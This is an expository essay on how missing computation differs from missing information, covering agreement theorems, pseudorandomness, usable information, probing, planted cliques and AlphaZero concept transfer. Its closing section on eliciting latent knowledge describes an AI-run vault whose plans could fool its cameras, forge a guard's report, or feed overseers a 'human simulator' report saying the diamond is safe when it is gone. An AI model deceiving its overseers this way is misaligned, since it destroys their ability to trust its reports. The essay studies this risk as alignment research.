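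### Can limited computation explain disagreement?

Robin Hanson found that missing information and missing computation have different effects in the theory of disagreement, which starts from a theorem that Robert Aumann published in 1976. Two agents have a *common prior* if they would believe the same things given the same evidence. Aumann proved that such agents cannot knowingly disagree.

*Are Disagreements Honest?* (Cowen and Hanson, 2004) explains the proof with two witnesses, John and Mary, who see a car speed away and estimate its age. Suppose they become mutually aware that John says five years and Mary says three. In every state of the world where they would be mutually aware of exactly this, John has some good reason to say five, so he would still say five if he knew only that he was in one of these states. Mary, knowing only the same thing, would still say three for the same reason.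 But they would then have identical evidence and different estimates, which a common prior rules out.

Real people cannot do the calculations that the theorem requires, so perhaps their limited computation lets differences in evidence persist as disagreement. Hanson's *For Bayesian Wannabes, Are Disagreements Not About Information?* (2003) tests this idea on agents who want to be perfect Bayesians but lack the computing power. Hanson, in *Four Puzzles in Information and Politics*, an earlier version of the argument, writes each agent's estimate as

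estimate = exact Bayesian value given the agent's evidence + error,

where the error can vary from state to state in any way at all.

Suppose two engineers are mutually aware that one puts the chance of a component failing at 70 per cent and the other at 50. Each estimate is the exact Bayesian value given what that engineer has seen, plus her error in computing it. Over all the states in which the engineers are mutually aware of these estimates, the exact values have the same average for both, because averaging over everything an engineer might have seen removes the effect of having seen it. The 20-point gap must therefore come from the errors. If each engineer believes that her own errors average zero, and sees what this implies, she must conclude that the other's errors average 20 points.

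So they now also disagree about an average error. That average is taken over all the states in question, so it is a fixed number, like a digit of pi, whichever state is actual. Private evidence about the component is therefore irrelevant to it. Hanson assumes that the agents share a common prior, are mutually aware of their disagreement, think themselves well calibrated, and accept a few easily computed consistency conditions. He concludes that their disagreements do not fundamentally come from differing information about the world, which leaves differences in computation. For example, two people may use different approximations to pi, know this about each other, and decline to calculate further.

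In a 1997 mailing-list post, *Re: Opinions as Evidence*, Hanson announced a draft titled "Disagreements are about Computation, Not Information". The published title is more cautious, and the assumption of a common prior is a good reason for caution. Cowen and Hanson acknowledge that this assumption makes a big difference and that some people regard any prior as rational. They attribute most human disagreement to priors under which each person believes he reasons better than others. An overseer and an AI model may also have different priors.

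The theorem also concerns why agents disagree, not how much they know. *The Complexity of Agreement* shows that two agents with a common prior can, with high probability, agree to within ε about a quantity between 0 and 1 after exchanging on the order of 1/ε² bits, and that they can compute what they need efficiently. For ε = 0.1, that is on the order of a hundred bits, however much evidence each agent has. Agreement takes so little communication partly because agents can agree without learning everything their combined evidence would show. For example, suppose two people have each privately tossed a coin, and the question is whether the coins match. Both put the chance at 1/2, so they agree from the start, although their combined evidence would settle the question.

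### A short seed and a million bits

Cryptographers can express missing computation in bits. A *pseudorandom generator* is a procedure that stretches a short random string, the seed, into a much longer one that no efficient test can distinguish from coin tosses with more than negligible success. If a generator turns a 128-bit seed into a million bits, the output has a Shannon entropy of at most 128 bits, because there are only 2¹²⁸ seeds.

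Johan Håstad, Russell Impagliazzo, Leonid Levin and Michael Luby (1999) defined a second kind of entropy for such strings. A source has *pseudoentropy* of at least k bits if no efficient test can distinguish it from some source whose true entropy is k bits. A million coin tosses have an entropy of a million bits, so the stretched seed has a pseudoentropy of about a million bits.

Suppose an overseer has read the first thousand bits and wants to predict the rest. Very probably only one seed fits what she has seen, so the remaining 999,000 bits have a conditional entropy of zero. But trying every seed at a trillion a second would take her about ten billion billion years. Andrew Yao proved in 1982 that a string passes every efficient test exactly when no efficient procedure can guess its next bit noticeably better than chance, so she would do about as well by tossing a coin.

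JAX, a software library that many AI developers use, generates random numbers this way, encrypting 1, 2, 3 and so on with the seed as the key. A developer who has kept the seed can reproduce every random choice in a training run. If the seed is lost, the developer is missing computation, but it looks just like missing information.

The generator is a fixed procedure, and by Shannon's measure no fixed procedure can increase entropy. For an efficient observer, however, the generator does increase entropy, by up to 999,872 bits in this example. Finzi, Qiu and colleagues prove a general form of this result in *From Entropy to Epiplexity*. Their proof assumes that secure generators exist, which nobody has proved, just as nobody has proved that factoring is hard.

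### Usable information

Pseudoentropy depends on whether any efficient test can tell two sources apart. An overseer more often wants to know how well a particular kind of reader could predict an answer. *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints* (2020), by Yilun Xu and colleagues, starts with the example of intercepting an opponent's encrypted messages. In Shannon's theory, the messages carry a great deal of information about the opponent's plans, but the interceptor cannot use it.

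The proposed measure depends on a set V of prediction rules that the reader is able to use. Each rule f takes what the reader sees, x, and returns a probability for every possible answer y. If the rule gives the true answer a probability p, it pays a penalty of log₂(1/p) bits. The reader's remaining uncertainty is the average penalty of the best rule in V:

H_V(Y | X) = the minimum over f in V of the average of log₂(1 / f[x](y)).

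H_V(Y) is the same quantity when the rules receive a blank in place of x. The *usable information* that X provides about Y is the difference,

I_V(X → Y) = H_V(Y) − H_V(Y | X).

If V contains every possible rule, this is Shannon's mutual information.

The one-bit pad from earlier shows how decryption can raise usable information. A reader has both the ciphertext and the key, each 0 or 1, and the message is "yes" if they match and "no" if they differ. Suppose each of the reader's rules can use only one of the two bits. Either bit alone leaves "yes" and "no" equally likely, so the best rule has a loss of one bit and the usable information is 1 − 1 = 0. If someone replaces the ciphertext with the decrypted message, a rule that uses this bit has no loss, and the usable information rises to 1 − 0 = 1 bit. Shannon's mutual information is one bit in both cases.

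Processing evidence can increase its usable information, even though under the data-processing inequality no processing can add information about the evidence's source. *Data Checklist* (2024) explains that the processing creates no new information and only makes the existing information more usable. The inequality holds for Shannon information but not for usable information.

Usable information also depends on direction. Two primes provide full usable information about their product to anyone who can multiply, but the product provides hardly any about the primes to a reader who cannot factor it. *Mecha-nudges for Machines* (2026) points out that usable information can be negative in a single case, if the reader would have done better by ignoring the input. For example, an overseer who thinks a program is equally likely to be safe or unsafe reads a misleading summary and lowers her probability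 that it is safe to 10 per cent. If the program is in fact safe, the summary provided log₂(0.1/0.5), or −2.3 bits, of usable information.

The measure puts both overseers from the first section on one scale. Suppose each wants to know the last digit of a large prime. The digit must be 1, 3, 7 or 9, which are about equally common, so the uncertainty is two bits. The first overseer's digit is in a sealed envelope. The second overseer has the 617-digit product of the prime and a larger one. The product's last digit doesn't help him. If it is 3, for instance, the prime could still end in any of the four digits, because 1 × 3 and 7 × 9 both end in 3. If V contains only fast rules, both overseers are missing two bits, as far as anyone knows.

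As with the extractor, this measure is hard to apply to a single case. If the digit is 7, a rule that always answers "7" incurs no penalty, so the two bits appear only when one rule has to handle numbers drawn at random. *From Entropy to Epiplexity* makes the related objection that usable information limits the time it takes to run a rule but not the time it takes to find one. An overseer judging a single unusual case can't assume that someone has already found the best rule for it.

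### Work that the receiver is spared

In *Logical Depth and Physical Complexity* (1988), Charles Bennett argued that the value of a message lies in the mathematical or other work that its originator has done and its receiver need not repeat, and he proposed a way to measure that work. A record of coin tosses contains a lot of information but has little value in this sense. A table of the positions of the moon and planets on every day for a century contains no more information than the equations of motion and the starting positions, but it is valuable because it saves its owner from having to recalculate the table.

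Bennett's measure, *logical depth*, is the running time of the fastest program that outputs a string, counting only programs at most a fixed number of bits longer than the shortest one. The length limit excludes a program that simply contains the table and prints it. A few extra bits are allowed because the shortest program may happen to be very slow. Bennett also proved that no quick process can turn a shallow string into a deep one, except with small probability. Depth therefore obeys a conservation law like Shannon's, but for time instead of information.

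By Bennett's measure, the 130 digits that Lu posted were worth about 4,900 days of graphics-chip time to anyone who would otherwise have repeated his calculation. The formal definition works better for long messages than for this short one. A program can store 130 digits in about 432 bits, less than a good factoring program needs, so a program that prints the stored digits is both shorter and faster than one that computes them.

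Depth also omits the time it takes to find a string's best description, counting only the time it takes to produce the string from that description. An overseer often lacks the computation to find the description. For example, the million bits generated from a 128-bit seed are shallow because a short program containing the seed prints them quickly, but someone without the seed would need an astronomical amount of work to predict them.

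### Structure and noise

Neither entropy nor depth distinguishes what a limited reader could learn from what will always look like noise to it. *Epiplexity*, short for "epistemic complexity", is an attempt to do so. Finzi and colleagues consider every program that can assign probabilities to the data X within T steps. They pick the program P* that minimises

length of P + average of log₂(1 / P(X)),

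which is the number of bits needed to write down the program and then to specify the data with its help. The length of P* is the epiplexity, S_T(X). The average that remains is the *time-bounded entropy*, H_T(X).

A million coin tosses have a time-bounded entropy of a million bits but almost no epiplexity, because no program predicts them better than a very short one ("every string is equally likely"). A string that alternates between 0 and 1, with the first digit chosen by a coin toss, also needs only a short program, and its time-bounded entropy is about one bit. Data with high epiplexity lie between these extremes and need a long program to predict them well.

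The paper uses the two quantities to address three apparent paradoxes. The first is that fixed procedures cannot create information, yet AI systems learn from data that fixed procedures generate. Finzi and colleagues studied this with cellular automata, which are rows of black and white cells in which a rule sets each cell's next colour from its current colour and those of its two neighbours. They trained language models to predict the state of a 64-cell row after 48 steps, using datasets of 100 million tokens (the small units of data that such models process). Rule 15 produces simple repetition, and the models soon predicted it perfectly. They made no progress with rule 30, so its output looked like pure noise. They kept improving slowly with rule 54, which Finzi and colleagues interpreted as high epiplexity.

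These results depend on the choice of reader. Under all three rules, the first row determines the last, so by Shannon's measure the last row adds no information. An ordinary program can apply rule 30 for 48 steps with 64 × 48 = 3,072 cell updates, far fewer operations than a language model performs on each row. That program is also short, so by the definition of S_T and H_T the output of rule 30 is neither complex nor random for any reader who can do this much computation. The experiment measured how hard the task is for a particular kind of neural network trained to produce the answer directly.

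The second paradox concerns order. By Shannon's measure, learning X and then Y conveys as much information as learning Y and then X. Finzi and colleagues trained models on chess games recorded in two formats, one with the moves before the final board and one with the board first. Guessing the moves from the board is hard, while the reverse is routine. With enough computation, the board-first format had higher time-bounded entropy and higher epiplexity. After further training, the models that had learned from it matched the others on chess puzzles and were clearly better at evaluating positions. The advantage on only one of the two tasks fits Finzi and colleagues' warning that epiplexity measures the amount of structure but doesn't show whether a given task needs it.

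The third paradox is the idea that a model can learn no more than the process that generated its data. Ilya Sutskever's example is a reader of a murder mystery who predicts the culprit's name just before the detective reveals it. That reader has to solve the crime, whereas the author could choose the murderer first and plant the clues afterwards. In a test of this idea, a model had to predict the result of applying rule 30 four times to a 32-cell row with h of the starting cells hidden. Its average penalty fell to h bits, which is the true uncertainty, but the computation needed to reach that level grew exponentially with h. That growth is consistent with trying all 2^h possible starting rows and discarding those that don't fit, a search that generating the data doesn't require.

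The authors also compared kinds of natural data, using 6 × 10¹⁸ arithmetic operations and models of up to 160 million parameters. Web text had the most epiplexity, chess games came next and small images had the least. Over 99 per cent of the information in the images counted as random. The ranking is more reliable than the amounts. Nobody can search all programs, so the authors estimate epiplexity from the training of neural networks, and their quicker method typically gives several times the value of their more rigorous one. They can prove only that some sources have epiplexity that grows with the logarithm of their length, much more slowly than their estimates for natural data suggest.

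### The dispute over probes

Language model researchers have argued about which of these quantities they are measuring. They train a small classifier, called a *probe*, to predict a property, such as whether a word is a noun, from the model's internal representation (the numbers it computes for each word). If the probe succeeds, they often conclude that the representation encodes the property. Many preferred simple probes, arguing that a complex one might learn the task on its own.

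Tiago Pimentel and colleagues challenged this practice in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020). The model computes its representation from the sentence, so by the data-processing inequality

I(property; representation) ≤ I(property; sentence).

A representation of a sentence cannot contain more information about its grammar than the sentence itself does. "Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure" argued that researchers who want to estimate how much it contains should use the best probe they can find, however complex, because a weak one underestimates the amount. But a high score is then little evidence about the language model in particular, since a sufficiently powerful probe could have extracted the property from the raw text.

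A simple probe must therefore be detecting how easily information can be extracted, and the replies differ over how to measure this. Elena Voita and Ivan Titov (2020) count the bits needed to transmit the correct labels to someone who has the representation, including the bits used to describe or train the probe. A probe that needs many examples or a complicated rule then scores worse than an equally accurate one that doesn't. John Hewitt and colleagues (2021) measured the usable information in a representation beyond what the same kind of probe can extract from a simple baseline. Using the words themselves as the baseline, they found that part-of-speech information remained accessible in deeper layers of a network than earlier work had suggested.

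Usable information seems to describe what researchers do with probes better than total information does. *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information* (2026) notes that a representation can contain a lot of information about a property but encode it in such a nonlinear form that a given reader can use little of it. A language model that makes grammar easy to read helps the probe in the same way that decryption helped the one-bit reader. The result therefore depends on the choice of probe, and the claim that "the model encodes this property" is incomplete unless the reader is specified.

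In *A Bayesian Framework for Information-Theoretic Probing* (2021), Pimentel and Ryan Cotterell revised this measure. Mutual information assumes a reader who already knows the true probabilities that connect sentences to their grammar, but a real probe has to learn them from a limited number of examples. Under the revised measure, processing can help and extra data can add information. When a probe fails on raw text, its accuracy score doesn't show whether it has seen too few labelled sentences, a shortage of evidence, or its rules are too simple, a shortage of computation.

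### Two gaps in one number

Most of these measures clearly separate what is random from what is predictable once the reader's computation limit is fixed. The million stretched bits are random to a reader who can't search 2¹²⁸ seeds and fully predictable to one who can. Changing the limit changes the result, sometimes abruptly. In another experiment with rule 54, Finzi and colleagues gave models increasing amounts of computation. The measured epiplexity rose at first, as the models learned more of the patterns that travel along the row and collide. Past a certain threshold it dropped sharply, because there was enough computation for a model to work through the steps one at a time, which required learning only the simple rule. An overseer who extrapolated from the results below that threshold would have expected the data to look increasingly complex.

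Missing computation can therefore be measured on the same scale as missing information for a specified reader, but the scale does not show which of the two is missing. A million coin tosses and a million pseudorandom bits generated from a short seed have practically the same pseudoentropy, time-bounded entropy and epiplexity. Nothing could predict the tosses, but if someone has kept the seed, the overseer could use it to compute all the pseudorandom bits.

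The table shows what else disappears by comparing four overseers who each want to know the last digit of a prime. The last three have the product of that prime and a larger one, drawn at random. The amounts of computation are those given earlier for numbers of the same size.

| What the overseer has | Uncertainty with unlimited computation | Uncertainty with a laptop | What would remove it |
|---|---|---|---|
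| A sealed envelope with the digit inside | 2 bits | 2 bits | Opening the envelope |
| A 4-digit product | 0 bits | 0 bits | A few divisions |
| A 260-digit product | 0 bits | 2 bits | About $414,000 |
| A 617-digit product | 0 bits | 2 bits | About four quadrillion dollars |

Usable information corresponds to the laptop column alone, where the envelope and the two large products have the same uncertainty. An overseer who has both columns can subtract one from the other to find how many of the missing bits are computational, which is none for the envelope and two for each large product. The 260-digit and 617-digit products still have identical entries, although only the 260-digit one is within reach of a well-funded team. Bits measure how uncertain the overseer is about the answer, so how much computation it would take to remove that uncertainty has to be measured separately.

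## Exchanging data for computation

An overseer who lacks computation can sometimes use extra data instead, and one who lacks data can sometimes use extra computation. This is the best argument that missing information and missing computation are not really different problems. If a budget can buy either one, and either would make up for the shortage, the overseer may not care which she lacked. The strength of the argument depends on how far each can replace the other.

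### A clique hidden in a random graph

Computer scientists often study the exchange through the *planted clique* problem, which Mark Jerrum and Luděk Kučera introduced in the 1990s. Take 10,000 people and toss a coin for each of the 49,995,000 pairs to decide whether the two are friends. Then secretly choose some of the people and make them all friends with each other. A clique is a group whose members are all friends with each other, and the task is to find the hidden one from the complete list of friendships.

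Suppose the hidden group has 15 members. In a graph this large, the coin tosses alone produce about 2 × 10¹⁶ cliques of that size, and nothing distinguishes the hidden one from the rest. Someone with unlimited computing power could list them all and would still have about 54 bits of uncertainty about which one is the hidden group.

Chance cliques quickly become rare as their size increases. The coin tosses produce about a dozen cliques of 21 on average, but a clique of 22 appears in only about one graph in 400. *Computational Lower Bounds for Sparse PCA* (2013) gives the general rule that a planted clique of more than 2 log₂ n members is almost surely the only one of its size. For 10,000 people, 2 log₂ n is 26.6, so 27 members are enough. The likeliest alternative to a hidden group of 27 replaces one member with an outsider who happens to be friends with the other 26, and the chance that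 such an outsider exists is about one in 500. An overseer has 266 bits of uncertainty about who is in the group before seeing the friendships, and about 0.002 bits afterwards.

She may still be unable to find the group. *Computational Barriers to Estimation from Low-Degree Polynomials* (2020) notes that the known polynomial-time methods need a clique of about √n members in a network of n people, or 100 here, ignoring constant factors. Larger groups are easier to find because their members have more extra friends. An outsider has about 5,000 friends, give or take 50. Each member of a hidden group of 800 has about 400 more than that, so the 800 people with the most friends are almost certainly the group. In a group of 27, the surplus is only 13, which is too small to distinguish from random variation.

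When the group has between 27 and roughly 100 members, the list determines the group, but nobody knows a polynomial-time method for finding it. *Statistical Problems with Planted Structures* (2018) formally states the conjecture, called the "PC Hypothesis", that no such method exists. Proofs so far cover only restricted kinds of computation. For example, *Sharp Thresholds Imply Circuit Lower Bounds* (2023) rules out polynomial-size circuits with a fixed number of layers for part of the range.

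Even if the conjecture is true, a searcher could probably find a hidden group of 27 among 10,000 people. *On the Hardness of Signaling* (2014) mentions a quasi-polynomial method. A simple search of this kind guesses five people who are all friends with one another, then keeps only the people who are friends with all five. If the guess was right, the other 22 members remain along with about 310 outsiders. Because 22 is more than the square root of the number remaining, fast methods have a good chance of finding them. About one guess in ten billion is right, which puts the search within reach of a well-equipped team. With a million people and a hidden group of 40, the same search would take more than 10³⁰ guesses. The conjecture is about how fast the work grows, so an overseer has to calculate separately how much work a particular graph would take.

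The table shows how the problem changes as the hidden group gets larger, with 10,000 people throughout.

| Hidden group | Uncertainty given all friendships | Finding the group |
|---|---|---|
| 15 | About 54 bits | Impossible |
| 27 | About 0.002 bits | About ten billion guesses, by the search above |
| 100 | Practically zero | Polynomial-time methods begin to work |
| 800 | Practically zero | Sort people by their number of friends |

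### More examples, less work

The overseer cannot make a hidden group larger, but she can often collect more examples of something she wants to learn. The number of examples a task requires, however much computation is available, is its *sample complexity*. *More data speeds up training time in learning halfspaces over sparse vectors* (2013) notes that extra examples can do no harm, because a learner can ignore them, and examines whether they can reduce training time.

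Suppose an AI system approves loans by a hidden rule based on 100 yes-or-no facts about each applicant. The rule consists of three lists of requirements, and the system approves anyone who meets every requirement on at least one list. An overseer wants to predict its decisions with at most 10 per cent errors. There are about 10¹⁴³ rules of this form. By a standard counting argument, about 3,300 past decisions are enough, with 95 per cent confidence, to eliminate every rule that errs more than 10 per cent of the time, so any rule that fits them all is accurate enough. But Leonard Pitt and Leslie Valiant proved in 1988 that finding such a rule is NP-hard, so a fast method that always worked would also give a fast solution to the satisfiability problem.

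With more data, she can use a cruder method. The rule "(A and B) or (C and D) or (E and F)" is equivalent to eight conditions that must all hold: "A or C or E", "A or C or F" and so on. With 100 facts, about 1.3 million conditions of this kind are possible. The overseer starts with all of them and crosses out every condition that some approved applicant fails to meet, which takes an ordinary computer a few hours. However, she is now choosing from a far larger family of rules, and the same counting argument requires about nine million decisions. (To check a rule that someone else proposes, she needs only 29 new ones.)

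The extra millions of decisions replace a search that nobody knows how to do quickly. A better method might predict just as well from fewer decisions, because Pitt and Valiant's proof applies only to a learner that has to state the rule as three lists.

In *Computational Sample Complexity* (1999), Scott Decatur, Oded Goldreich and Dana Ron proved that, if certain ciphers are secure, a fast learner may need many more examples on some problems than a learner with unlimited computation, and that the difference can be arbitrarily large. In a toy version, every example contains the same 617-digit product of two primes, and one example in a thousand also contains one of the primes. A single example determines both primes, but a fast learner will typically need about a thousand examples to find them.

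*Using More Data to Speed-up Training Time* (2012), by Shai Shalev-Shwartz, Ohad Shamir and Eran Tromer, showed that a moderate increase in examples can reduce the running time exponentially, even when no available rule fits the data perfectly. The problem it used was artificial, like those built from ciphers. *More data speeds up training time in learning halfspaces over sparse vectors* later gave a more natural case, in which the learner predicts the result of a weighted vote over n items and each example involves at most three of them. With unlimited computation, on the order of n examples are enough. The paper's fast method needs on the order of n², and no fast method can succeed with on the order of n examples if a well-studied problem in logic is as hard as most researchers believe. For 10,000 items, n is ten thousand examples and n² is a hundred million, before adjusting for the accuracy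 required.

In practice, more data does not always make training faster. *Less Data, Faster Training* (2026) links faster learning to repeating smaller datasets. But a learner with a large dataset can do the same by repeating only part of it.

### Predicting a computation one cannot run

Examples can also pass on the results of computation done elsewhere. *Power of data in quantum machine learning* (Huang et al., 2020) shows that an ordinary computer can learn from examples to predict some outputs of a quantum computer that it could not calculate on its own in any reasonable time.

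In a simple case, 100 numbers set the starting state of a large quantum circuit, and the output is the average result of a measurement at the end. Quantum mechanics makes this output a weighted sum of products of two inputs, however complicated the circuit is. There are 5,050 such products, counting the squares, so 5,050 varied examples with exact outputs are enough to solve for the weights. An ordinary computer can then predict the output for a new set of inputs with about ten thousand multiplications. Real measurements are noisy, so the learner needs more examples, but it never has to simulate the circuit.

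Examples save a learner a hard computation only if producing them took work that the learner could not do. Anyone can produce solved factoring problems, for instance, by picking two primes and multiplying them. A million such examples give a learner nothing it could not have quickly produced itself, so they do not make factoring any easier. In cryptographers' terms, an efficient simulator could have generated them.

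### Advice strings and trained weights

*Turing Machines That Take Advice* (1982), by Richard Karp and Richard Lipton, gives a formal model of help prepared in advance. A machine receives an extra string, called the *advice*, which may depend on the length of the input but not on the input itself. The complexity class P/poly contains the problems that a machine can solve in polynomial time with advice of polynomial length.

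One fast test for primes, for example, takes the number in question and a second number, called the base, but with any single base it wrongly passes some numbers that are not prime. Jonathan Sorenson and Jonathan Webster established by a long search that no non-prime below 3 × 10²³ passes with all of the first twelve primes (2, 3, 5 and so on up to 37) as bases. Those twelve bases fit on one line and make the test reliable for every number of up to 23 digits.

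The definition of P/poly does not restrict where the advice comes from, so advice can contain answers that no computation produced. For example, one bit for each input length n could encode whether the nth computer program ever stops, which no algorithm can determine for every program. Huang and colleagues treat training examples as a restricted form of advice because someone with a more powerful machine supplies them before the learner sees the question. A witness, by contrast, comes after the question and concerns only one input.

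The weights of a trained model resemble advice because training fixes them before the questions arrive, they help with many inputs, and they spare the user the work of training. The weights are simply stored computation for a developer who has kept the training data, the program and the random seed, since she could in principle recompute them exactly.

For an outsider who has only a language model's weights, those weights contain both stored computation and stored evidence. The model may be able to multiply and also to reproduce the date of a flood reported in a parish newsletter. The outsider could have worked out the multiplication himself, but without the newsletter no amount of computing would give him the date. The weights are also less reliable than formal advice, which by definition leads to the right answer on every input.

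### AlphaZero and the grandmasters

The rules of chess determine whether each position is won, drawn or lost with best play, so finding the result takes computation but no further information. For positions with at most seven pieces, programmers have calculated all the results, more than 400 trillion, and stored them in about 18 terabytes of tables, where a program can look them up instead of repeating the computation.

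DeepMind's program AlphaZero learned chess by playing 44 million games against itself. *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero* (McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues, 2022) reports many correspondences between the program's internal representations and human chess concepts, although it had never seen a human game. The rules of chess fit on a few pages, while AlphaZero's network has more than 20 million weights. Epiplexity is meant to capture this kind of contrast. Yet everything AlphaZero gets right about which moves are best follows from the rules, so by Shannon's measure it has no information about the best moves that a beginner with the rulebook lacks.

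Grandmasters know the rules of chess as well as anyone, but they could still learn from AlphaZero. In *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025) looked for concepts in the network that human players do not use. They compared the lines of play that AlphaZero preferred with those it rejected, and searched for directions in its internal representation that separated the two. They then tested whether each concept could be taught to an earlier version of AlphaZero that seldom chose the right move in positions illustrating the concept. This stage, which included choosing a suitable earlier version, eliminated 97.6 per cent of the concepts. Another filter removed 27.1 per cent of the rest because they were not specific enough to AlphaZero's games as opposed to human ones.

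The teaching test gives a rough estimate of how much computation examples can replace. Fifty passes through a small set of positions brought the student to a level that self-play training would have taken 10,000 to 250,000 rounds to reach. The researchers measured this on positions the student had not seen, so it had not simply memorised the answers.

Four grandmasters, all current or former world champions, then took part in a three-phase study. Each first solved puzzles illustrating three or four concepts. Next they saw the same puzzles with AlphaZero's preferred continuations, but with no name or explanation for the concepts. Finally they solved new puzzles based on the same concepts. Together they found AlphaZero's move in 13 of 52 puzzles in the first phase and 24 of 51 in the third. All four improved. The largest improvement was from 0 of 12 to 5 of 12, and the smallest was from 6 of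 16 to 7 of 15.

In one puzzle, a grandmaster developed his bishop to a natural square. AlphaZero first used the bishop to provoke a black pawn into advancing, then retreated it to the same square. The pawn's advance weakens the black king, though the maneuver appears to waste time. White can later come out ahead by giving up the queen for a knight and a bishop, a sacrifice that loses if the pawn has not advanced. The grandmaster called the idea clever after seeing the line. He could have found it from the position and the rules, and once shown it, he could check much of it himself.

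The study is small, and Schut and colleagues call it a proof of concept. Scores rose on eight of the thirteen concepts, stayed the same on three and fell on two. An earlier version of the paper, *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* (Schut, Tomašev and colleagues, 2023), describes a grandmaster who found the right move for one concept before the teaching but missed it on a new puzzle afterwards. The average gain was 0.85 puzzles per concept, with a reported standard error of 0.12. That error looks too small, because eight rises and two falls with a net gain of 11 puzzles imply a standard error of at least 0.3. Even with that larger error, the gain would still be well above zero. But the study had no comparison group, and the researchers acknowledge that the first puzzles may have primed the players to look for strange moves in general.

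The scoring also mixes two kinds of learning. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's move, which depends on random choices made during training as well as on the rules of chess. If two moves are equally good, learning which one AlphaZero plays is learning a fact about the program. The players may therefore have gained some missing information about AlphaZero along with the computation they were missing about chess. Scoring moves by the results they lead to would separate the two.

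### Learning without new facts

People can close a computational gap without a teacher by noticing something in what they already know. For example, a historian who knows the details of every modern war may be surprised when she realises how few of them were between two democracies. *Fact-Free Learning* (Aragones et al., 2005) attributes such surprises partly to computational complexity. It proves that searching a database for a small set of variables that accounts for a given share of the variation in an outcome is computationally hard. With 100 variables, there are about 17 trillion ways to choose ten. Anyone who receives a suggested set can check it with one calculation, so a colleague who suggests which ten to look at is supplying a witness. The paper describes mathematics as consisting entirely of fact-free learning.

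In an empirical field, the existing data determine how well a set of ten variables fits the past, but not whether the pattern will hold next year. Among 17 trillion sets, some will fit well by luck, and testing whether a pattern holds requires data that nobody has collected yet.

In September 2026, scientists disagreed about whether an AI had made a discovery from public data alone. Anthropic's *Claude discovers a novel enzyme system with CRISPR-like repeats* (2026) credited its Claude agents with the discovery and described the company's scientists as giving only high-level direction. *Claude AI discovers CRISPR-like gene-editing system* (Goel, 2026) reported that about 950 agents had examined more than 200,000 known enzymes in 21 hours. On this account, the pattern was already in public DNA databases and the agents did the work of finding it. But The Irish Times' *Did Anthropic’s artificial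 intelligence really make a scientific discovery on its own?* (2026) reported that Mario Rodríguez Mestre of the University of Copenhagen said his group had studied the same system for four years and had shared its unpublished findings with Claude. He asked whether Anthropic had used them in training, though he said he could not be sure. Anthropic replied that it had not trained Claude on any user transcripts, and NDTV's *Did AI Discover A New Gene-Editing Tool?* described no established evidence that it had used his work. In Anthropic's technical report, *Autonomous AI agents discover reverse transcriptases with tandem repeat arrays*, Yoon, Athukoralage and colleagues write that session transcripts show Claude spotting the unusual repeats directly in the DNA sequences. This supports the company's account, but a model that had absorbed a hint from Mestre's findings in training might have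 produced similar transcripts, and the discovery itself would look the same.

### The limits of the exchange

If the evidence settles a yes-or-no question, the answer is one bit long, even if working it out would take a thousand years. A short message can therefore always replace the computation, provided that the recipient has good reason to trust it. Sometimes she can check the message without trusting the sender. For example, if she receives the names of the 27 people in the hidden group, she can quickly check the 351 friendships among them. But if the message is that there is no hidden group, she generally has to rely on the sender, as with a claim that a program has no hidden trigger.

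Computation can replace data only up to a point. With unlimited computing power, the overseer of the loan system could manage with 3,300 decisions instead of nine million, but ten decisions would leave countless rules that fit all ten and give different answers for the next applicant. Unlimited computing power would also let her find a hidden group of 27 instead of 100, but not one of 15. Someone would have to tell her the names of those 15, and she could not confirm them by checking friendships, because about 2 × 10¹⁶ other groups would pass the same test.

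## Latent knowledge that costs too much to rederive

A trained model may already have done a computation that its overseer lacks the resources to repeat. In *Eliciting latent knowledge*, published by the Alignment Research Center, Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021) look for a way to train models to report the results honestly. They want a method that works however the model reasons, so they drop a proposal as soon as they can describe one plausible model on which it would fail. These failures differ in what the overseer still lacks.

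### The SmartVault

The SmartVault is an imaginary building that protects a diamond with sensors and machinery too complicated for people to operate, so an AI system operates it. The system relies on a *predictor*, a model that predicts what the camera will show next, given the footage so far and a proposed sequence of actions. People judge whether the predicted videos look good, and the system searches for actions that lead to videos they would approve.

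People can follow a simple plan, such as shutting a door on a robber, but not one with thousands of coordinated steps, so they have to judge the complex plan by the camera's video. If a robber takes the diamond and leaves a picture of it in front of the camera, the video looks as good to them as if the diamond were safe.

The predictor has to take the picture into account to predict correctly that the camera will keep showing a diamond. Its internal computation therefore reflects the tampering, but its output is a video in which nothing looks wrong.

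The owners could get new evidence by installing more cameras or sending a guard to look. Christiano and colleagues think this is sensible but do not want to depend on it, because a sufficiently capable system might find a plan that fools every sensor, or one that incapacitates the guard and forges his report. They would rather ask the predictor whether the diamond is still in the room.

### Two reporters

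The predictor produces only videos, so the owners attach a *reporter*, a second model that reads the predictor's internal values and answers questions in words. They can train it only on scenes people understand well enough to supply the right answers, and they have to hope that it will also answer honestly about scenes people don't understand.

Christiano and colleagues describe two reporters that this training could produce. For simplicity, they assume that people and the predictor both reason with a *Bayes net*, a network in which each variable's probabilities depend on the variables that feed into it. A person's network might include the variable "where is the diamond?", with values such as "in the vault" and "in a robber's pack". The predictor might instead have a variable for what is at each point in space.

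The *direct translator* searches those points for the diamond and converts its position into the person's terms. The *human simulator* uses only the predicted video and infers what a person watching it would conclude. If a robber walks out with the diamond in full view, both reporters output "gone". If he leaves a picture of it behind, the direct translator still outputs "gone", but the human simulator outputs "safe".

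The two reporters agree on every training scene, so people's answers do not determine which one training will produce. More answers on scenes like these would not help. If people sometimes make mistakes, training favors the human simulator, because it reproduces those mistakes.

### Better answers to train on

One remedy is for a trusted person to operate the vault by hand, try to fool colleagues who watch the video, and then say what happened. Suppose a person could think of a hundred weaknesses in the camera software, and the operator exploits number 9. His colleagues see the video and the list of actions. They happen to think of numbers 12, 17 and 90, check for those, and conclude that nobody tampered with the camera.

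The colleagues lack computation. They have the list of actions and would have recognised the trick if they had thought of weakness number 9, so the operator's explanation would serve them as a witness. A reporter that simulates these colleagues gets the scene wrong, which was the aim of the remedy. But training might instead produce a reporter that simulates a more patient person, who checks all hundred weaknesses. That reporter would answer correctly about every trick the operator could devise, while still considering only what people already understand.

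Thinking longer with existing concepts would not reveal an attack if the SmartVault exploited something people do not understand. Christiano and colleagues imagine an effect in transistors, due to undiscovered physics, that corrupts a computer's memory under conditions that look harmless. If existing measurements already point to the effect, people need more analysis and a new theory. Otherwise, they also lack evidence and need new experiments.

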